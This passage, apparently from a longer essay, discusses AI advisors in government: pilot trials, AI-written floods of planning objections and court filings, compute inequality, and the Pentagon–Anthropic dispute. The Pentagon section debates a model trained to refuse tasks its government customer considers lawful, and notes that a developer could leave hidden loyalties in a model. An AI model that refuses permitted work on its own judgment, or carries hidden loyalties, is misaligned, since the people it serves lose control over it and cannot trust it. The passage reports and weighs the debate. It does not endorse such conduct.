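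Much of the value of superhuman advice can therefore be lost if the person deciding doesn't follow it. The caseworkers didn't know how reliable their chatbot was, and people might be more willing to trust a system with a long public record. But an official who follows every recommendation no longer provides a check on the system, while overruling good advice a quarter of the time wastes much of its value.

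People also have to keep using the tool. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a 14-week pilot of a real chatbot for Los Angeles caseworkers. Use tended to decline, and successful adoption needed continuing support from the organisation. As with the American cities' new letters, a tool that works can still fall out of use if it isn't part of anyone's routine.

A trial in Sri Lanka, scheduled to run from September 2026 to September 2027, is meant to test policymaking more directly. About 60 middle-ranking and senior officials are taking part, and half get an AI system that searches government documents and evaluations of past programmes. de Silva (2026) describes the plan in *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use* and says that the effect of such systems on the use of evidence in policymaking "remains untested". The researchers will ask officials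 about their attitudes and habits, and examine how much evidence appears in their policy documents. With only about 30 officials in each group, the trial can reliably detect only a large effect. A policy paper can also cite more research without recommending a better policy.

### Which failures cheap advice could mend

Cheap advice should help most when a government would act if it knew what to do. The clearest example is the Brazilian mayors, some of whom adopted a useful policy after a 45-minute explanation. An advisor could explain thousands of policies the same way. The benefit is probably largest for small governments that have never had a research department.

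An AI advisor should also help where there are too few people to read and analyse information. The New Zealand Initiative's *Smart Support for Councillors* (2025) describes part-time councillors who get hundreds of pages of financial models and engineering specifications a few days before a vote. With no independent advice, they depend on the full-time staff they are supposed to oversee. An advisor could read everything overnight and tell a councillor that the cost estimate for a new bridge is based on twice as much traffic as the town has ever had. The Colorado trial is a reason not to assume this will save time, since people may spend as long checking the AI's work as they would have spent doing it, but that matters less for councillors who weren't going to read all those pages anyway.

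Advice can do much less about inertia. The American cities had the evidence and had already done most of the work, but they dropped most of the letters. An AI delegate might do better than an advisor, because it could keep sending a letter until somebody told it to stop. Good letters would then survive without anyone's attention, but so would bad ones. Someone with authority would also have to set up the delegate and let it write to residents in the city's name, and city employees said the main difficulty was getting their leaders to make such things a priority.

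Politicians' motives are even harder for an advisor to change. Honest advice might change the mind of a councillor who opposes private schools because of a mistake about how well they do, but better figures on parents' satisfaction won't change a councillor's wish to keep the support of a teachers' union. A leader with such a motive can still use the advisor, for example to find the most persuasive case against private schools. Shulman answers that voters with their own advisors would see through this, but so far few voters consult one.

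The law can limit what officials do even when everyone involved agrees. Colorado required the data on benefit claims to stay inside its own computer system, so the researchers had to use models they could run there instead of the strongest commercial ones. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a laboratory with a working test still needed authorisation to use it. An advisor can tell a mayor which laws block a plan, find an exception that the city's lawyers have missed or draft an amendment. If the amendment has to go through the national parliament, the mayor still needs a majority there. Some of the laws that slow governments down exist to protect people from hasty government action.

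## Whether governments or private actors would gain more capacity

If a tax authority and a company it audits both get a superhuman advisor, both will do better work, which is an *absolute* gain for each. Whether the authority collects more of the tax it is owed depends on the *relative* gain, or which of them improves more. But much of what governments do isn't a contest. A council that inspects its bridges sooner or pays rent rebates faster is better off regardless of what companies do with their advisors.

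The same advisor can still help one side of a contest more than the other. Suppose a regulator needs 12 months to change a rule, two for analysis and ten for consultation, legal review and a vote. A firm needs three months to redesign its product to get around the rule, two for analysis and one for building. If the advisor cuts the analysis to almost nothing, the regulator needs about ten months and the firm about one. The firm can then redesign its product about ten times during each rule change, up from four. The regulator falls further behind because analysis took up two-thirds of the firm's time but only a sixth of the regulator's.

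The regulator could try to shorten the other ten months, but the public gets to object during that time. It might do better to ban a harmful result instead of a particular design, because such a ban would be harder to redesign around. An advisor could help the regulator write that rule.

### Who is taking up AI faster

Surveys of staff don't show governments far behind private employers in using AI. Gallup figures in Makridis's *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector* show that 43% of American public employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the last quarter of 2025, compared with 41% in the private sector. Private employees were more likely to use it at least several times a week (25% versus 21%). These figures overstate how well government compares, because more of its staff work at desks. In finance, 40% of employees use AI at least several times a week.

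Figures from 2026 are similar. Trinity College Dublin's *AI Economy in Ireland 2026* (2026) reports that 43% of private organisations and 36% of public ones had AI tools in active use, but the survey covered only 250 organisations, so the gap could be due to chance. ITIF's *Over 70% of public servants worldwide use AI* (2026) reports that in a Google-sponsored survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries, more than 70% used AI but only 18% thought their governments used it effectively. Businesses also lag behind their workers in using AI. State of AI, summarising a Federal Reserve note from April 2026, reports that 41% of American workers use generative AI for work, while 18% of firms have adopted it.

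Private and public organisations differ more clearly in how they direct this use. Makridis reports that 53% of private employees and 37% of public ones say their organisation has a clear AI strategy. Until recently, many American federal agencies treated AI mainly as a risk, so they put privacy, security and procurement checks before experiments. Governments also have few AI specialists. Under 0.3% of public-sector job advertisements are for AI work, compared with just under 2% overall. Pay is probably part of the reason, since AI companies want the same people.

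Legal duties may be the most lasting reason governments would gain less capacity than private actors. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) points out that federal judges in the United States are not allowed to use AI to draft opinions, although the people suing in their courts can use it to draft everything. Former officials quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* warn that courts could overturn rules that agencies made with AI's help. Private firms face restrictions too, since a client can forbid its lawyers to use AI on a case. But a company can usually turn a customer away without giving reasons, while a benefits office must explain its refusal to a claimant. Governments could fix their shortage of specialists with money, but few people would want them to drop the duty to give reasons.

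### What cheap drafting has done to public offices

Members of the public can start using AI without a procurement process. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) looked for public services strained by requests that AI had made easy to produce, a problem they call *agentic flooding*. They began with 2,288 services in 12 countries and kept a case only if an official or a reputable outside source blamed AI for the surge in requests. In 87% of the 84 remaining cases, people were using AI to write legally sophisticated text and doing the rest themselves.

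Submissions became more complex in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely blame AI for a 55% rise in cases in 2025. Some of the letters they received ran to more than 4,000 pages. In Brazil, some people used AI to forge medical certificates for disability benefits.

Residents in England can buy an AI-written objection to a planning application for £45 from one service or £99 from another, according to The Negotiator's *‘Supercharged’ AI-created nimbyism to jam planning*. Peters reports in *Drowning in AI tide* that one AI-driven campaign produced at least 1,588 objections to a single application in Manchester. A Computer Weekly columnist put the cost of having an AI agent write and submit a council tax appeal at about 12p. The Planning Advisory Service, which helps English councils, has responded by writing *Guidelines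 for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations* for the AI systems themselves to read.

Freedom of information requests have risen less sharply. Peters reports increases of 6% in Telford and Wrekin and 7% in the London borough of Merton. In *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* (2026), the ICO, which is the regulator, also complains about complexity, since some requests misquote the law and staff have to work out what the person wanted. In *Generative complaints*, Rosenbaum calls the evidence that AI is behind the British increases circumstantial, though he would be surprised if AI played no part. Schmitz and colleagues don't claim to have proved the cause either, and some of the surges they report began before ChatGPT existed.

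There are also places where the flood hasn't arrived. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* ran 144 comments on two American telecommunications proceedings through a detector, which classed 91% as entirely human. Most came from companies and trade groups, which already had people to write them. (Claude wrote the post, as the institute cheerfully admits.)

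The best-documented case of lobbying with these tools comes from Southern California, where the regional air quality board proposed fees on gas furnaces and water heaters, starting at $100 and $50. Its staff expected the rules to prevent nearly 2,500 early deaths. A public affairs consultant hired CiviClick, which sells an "AI-powered" advocacy platform. The agency, which usually gets fewer than five comments on an agenda item, received more than 20,000 messages against the rules. The board rejected them 7 to 5, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. When staff wrote to a small sample of the senders, five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the message.

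Insiders thought the messages had almost certainly influenced the vote. But nearly 40 local governments also opposed the rules, a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue, and nobody has established how much of the text AI wrote. Environmental groups have asked officials to investigate, according to Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules*. CiviClick sent its appeal to more than half a million people in its database. An AI delegate could write an equally good letter for any resident, but few residents could reach that many people.

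### An office that can read 1,000 letters and gets 20,000

Suppose a planning office has enough staff to read 1,000 letters about a new housing estate, but it receives 20,000. A campaign generated 19,000 of them with varied wording. People wrote the other 1,000 on their own, and ten of those contain something the planners don't know, for example that the lower field floods every spring.

If the staff read 1,000 randomly chosen letters, they will learn the main objections, since a complaint that appears in a tenth of the letters will turn up about 100 times. But each of the ten useful letters has only a 5% chance of being among them. The chance that staff miss all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%.

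An AI system can read everything. Suppose it picks out nine of the ten useful letters and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, which is about 400. The staff then read some 410 letters instead of 1,000 and find nearly everything that matters. Existing tools already do part of this job. Consult, a British government tool, sorted tens of thousands of responses into themes in about two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. The tool agreed with at least one of two groups of experts 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. The tool's test was easier because when the groups disagreed, it could match either one. In an evaluation on a Scottish consultation, French, Ryall and colleagues (2026) gave Consult 0.76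 out of 1 for matching responses to themes and found that its ranking of the themes was nearly identical to the experts'.

The time savings are smaller when the whole job is counted. PlanAI, a tool for English planning offices, cut one analysis from 18.5 hours to 16 minutes. But according to MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), some councils spent two to three weeks removing personal details, formatting the data and rerunning the tool. In Greater Cambridge, people could ask for a human to read their response, and about 5% did. If 5% of the 20,000 letters in the example needed a human reader, those 1,000 letters would use up the office's entire capacity.

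Reading a letter also doesn't establish who sent it or whether it is true. If the campaign's next 19,000 letters each include an invented flooded cellar, the AI will flag thousands of them as new information, and someone will have to inspect the field. Schmitz and colleagues recommend digital identity checks, which would stop a campaign from using people's names without their knowledge, but a real person could still approve a letter containing a false story.

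Someone must also decide how much the letters should count. English planners are supposed to give an objection the same consideration whether one person or dozens raise it, as longwall points out in *How AI is slowing down the planning system*. American rulemaking is similar. Stuart Shapiro, a former White House budget official, told Stat News in *Flood of comments on White House grantmaking overhaul is largely negative* (2026) that public comments are "not a vote". Under these rules, 19,000 copies should add to the workload but carry no more weight than one. Members of elected boards, however, have good reason to care how many voters are angry. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests that agencies let AI group the comments, give near-duplicates a different weight, and publish the weights. Publishing them would at least let people debate the choice.

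### What people without lawyers gain

Many of the people behind these floods previously had no practical way to make their case. About three-quarters of the 20 million civil cases filed each year in American state courts involve someone without a lawyer, according to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026). In New York's eviction cases in 2013, 98% of tenants had no lawyer.

The effects are easiest to measure in the federal courts. Shah and Levy found that the share of civil cases with a self-represented party, excluding prisoners' cases, stayed near 11% for almost two decades, then reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The number of such cases rose from an average of about 23,000 a year to 41,490. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports another 29,323 such cases in 2026 by May. Each case also produces more paperwork. By spring 2025, a typical court was handling 158%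 more filings and orders from the first six months of these cases than before ChatGPT. Courts still close the cases as quickly as before, but only Congress can add judges.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that household debt was rising too and that federal agencies had stopped bringing many cases on people's behalf. It adds that self-represented filings rose by 42% between 2008 and 2012 without AI. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) used prisoners' petitions in the same districts as a comparison and found that self-representation rose by 6.6 percentage points more among everyone else. That rules out changes that affected a whole courthouse, but not debt, since prisoners are sued over car loans less often. The text of the complaints is more persuasive evidence, because an AI-text detector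 flagged one of 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022 and 18% of a sample from early 2026. Georgetown Law distrusts such detectors, and they can misjudge a single document, but random errors wouldn't produce that rise. AI use is clearly growing, though some of these people would have sued without it.

People who represent themselves with AI's help don't seem to win more often. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, used features of the writing to identify self-drafted complaints that were probably AI-assisted. These cited more law, but judges dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the other self-drafted complaints. AI may give people false confidence, or the people who turn to it may be those whose cases lawyers had declined. Shah and Levy found little change in the overall pattern of results, and outright wins remain below 1%. But settlements within six months of filing rose from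 about 390 a quarter to more than 900. Some of those settlements may be for trivial sums, but they are the best evidence that people are getting something from court that they wouldn't have got before.

The poorest gained less than others. Cohen-Sasson reports that the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver, which courts grant to people who can't afford to file, fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. But total filings grew so much that the number with waivers must have risen, from roughly 1,760 to 2,310 a quarter.

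Companies that take people to court can use AI too. Georgetown Law cites evidence that companies use it to file debt-collection suits in bulk in state courts, where they often win because the borrower never replies. A borrower who can now write a reply in ten minutes gains a great deal, even if the company's lawyers also work faster, because losing by default was the worst possible outcome.

How governments respond to the flood of requests could undo this. The quickest way to reduce requests is to raise fees or require in-person visits, and governments had already added such obstacles in 14 of the 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected. Australia has considered bringing back fees for information requests. A $30 fee would deter some tenants but no property companies. In 21 of the 84 cases, governments instead introduced their own AI tools, which keeps the service open but takes longer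 to arrange.

### Whether everyone would get the same advisor

The best advice is still expensive, even though poorer people can now get better advice than before. Zhang and colleagues, who work for a company that tests legal AI, report that revenue at the largest American law firms grew by 13% in 2025 while the hours they billed barely rose. They suggest that as clients move routine work to cheaper firms, the largest firms keep the work for which clients will pay almost anything. Part of this shift predates AI. In an October 2026 test on long legal tasks, the leading model fully completed only about a quarter of them, so clients with a lot at stake still have reason to pay for human lawyers.

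Better models could reduce that advantage, but whoever has more money can also buy more computing. Suppose a single attempt by an AI has a 5% chance of finding the argument that wins a case. A hundred attempts then have a 99% chance. At 48 cents each, the price of a long question to GPT-6.2 Astra, they cost $48, which most tenants could afford. If the chance is one in a thousand, a hundred attempts succeed less than 10% of the time, and a 99% chance takes about 5,000 attempts and $2,400, which the landlord might pay but the tenant probably couldn't. The real advantage would be smaller, because someone would have to recognise the winning argument among 5,000, and the attempts might all repeat one mistake. It would matter most in hard, valuable disputes and hardly at all for a rebate form.

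A national government can easily afford $2,400, so unequal access to computing is mainly a problem for citizens and small councils. Models that aren't for sale are a bigger concern for national governments. AI companies use their newest systems internally before releasing them, and they hold some back, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos. A company negotiating a safety rule could therefore prepare with a better advisor than its regulator has. A lead of a few months wouldn't matter for most government work, but it could matter a lot in that negotiation, which may determine how strictly the government supervises the company. Regulators could demand access to a model as soon as its developer starts using it internally.

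### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A government that can buy the best model may still have to accept the seller's terms. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first leading AI company to put models on classified government networks. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy, and that September it asked for Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

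The Pentagon refused those terms. In March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. His department gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in work for the department, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws.

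Anthropic won the first case on 27 August, when a federal judge in California set aside one of the designations. The judge found that the law covered sabotage by an adversary, not a company's good-faith insistence on its contract, and that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the government was expected to appeal.

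On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law behind it covers the risk that any person might "manipulate" how a product works. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, and that the company's motives, which the judges had "no reason to doubt", didn't matter. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the ruling doesn't ban Anthropic's products from the rest of the federal government. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every contractor. The administration urged the court to refuse on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

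The Pentagon's case is that the elected president and Congress, which writes the laws on surveillance, should decide how the government uses AI, rather than Anthropic, which nobody elected. A supplier that trains a model to refuse certain tasks can change those refusals in the next version, and a commander can't check in advance which tasks the model will refuse. A weapon that might refuse a lawful order during a battle is a military risk, even if the manufacturer has good reasons for the refusal.

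Anthropic replies that any company may decide what it sells. In Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), its side argues that the government can decline to buy the model if it doesn't meet the government's needs. Blacklisting goes further because it cuts the company off from contractors' defence work and may discourage other suppliers from setting limits. "Lawful" is also a weaker limit than it sounds when a department's own lawyers decide whether the law allows what the department wants to do.

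Each side had power over the other. The Pentagon depended on Anthropic enough to need six months to remove its products, but the company couldn't stop it from removing them. A government with only one possible supplier would be in a much weaker position. The dispute also bears on Shulman's proposal that AI soldiers should reject illegal orders, because the supplier would have to train them to refuse. The ruling was about tasks the Pentagon considers authorised, so it doesn't rule out such training. But if a government can treat any refusal as manipulation, few companies will want to train AI to refuse orders without its consent.

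### Models that the public owns

A government that owned its model wouldn't have to negotiate with a supplier over what the model may do. It could publish the model's instructions, keep citizens' questions off company servers and give everyone the same free advisor without advertising. It could also keep the service running if a company raised its prices or went bankrupt.

Building their own models would be expensive for governments. They would have to compete for specialists they already struggle to hire, and private companies might still be months ahead. Britain gave up its own chatbot partly because Microsoft was offering departments a free one. It would be cheaper to run a published model on publicly owned computers. The supplier would then no longer control its daily use, but any flaw or hidden loyalty the developer left in the model would remain.

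How much a weaker model matters depends on the work. A council can sort 20,000 letters well with last year's model, because sorting letters doesn't get harder as fast as models improve. A competition authority facing a company with the newest model needs equally good models and would probably have to buy them, preferably from more than one supplier.

The more serious objection is that whoever runs the government would in practice control a publicly owned model. Anthropic's limits on surveillance were an obstacle to the Pentagon because Anthropic was a separate organisation with its own lawyers. A ministry that owned the model could quickly remove such limits, and could tilt the advice that citizens get about the ministry itself. Some countries protect their central banks and public broadcasters from such pressure with fixed terms of office and separate funding, and a public AI body could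 have the same protections. Its board would also need the right to refuse a minister's request to change the model, but the minister would then have much the same complaint about the board that the Pentagon had about Anthropic.
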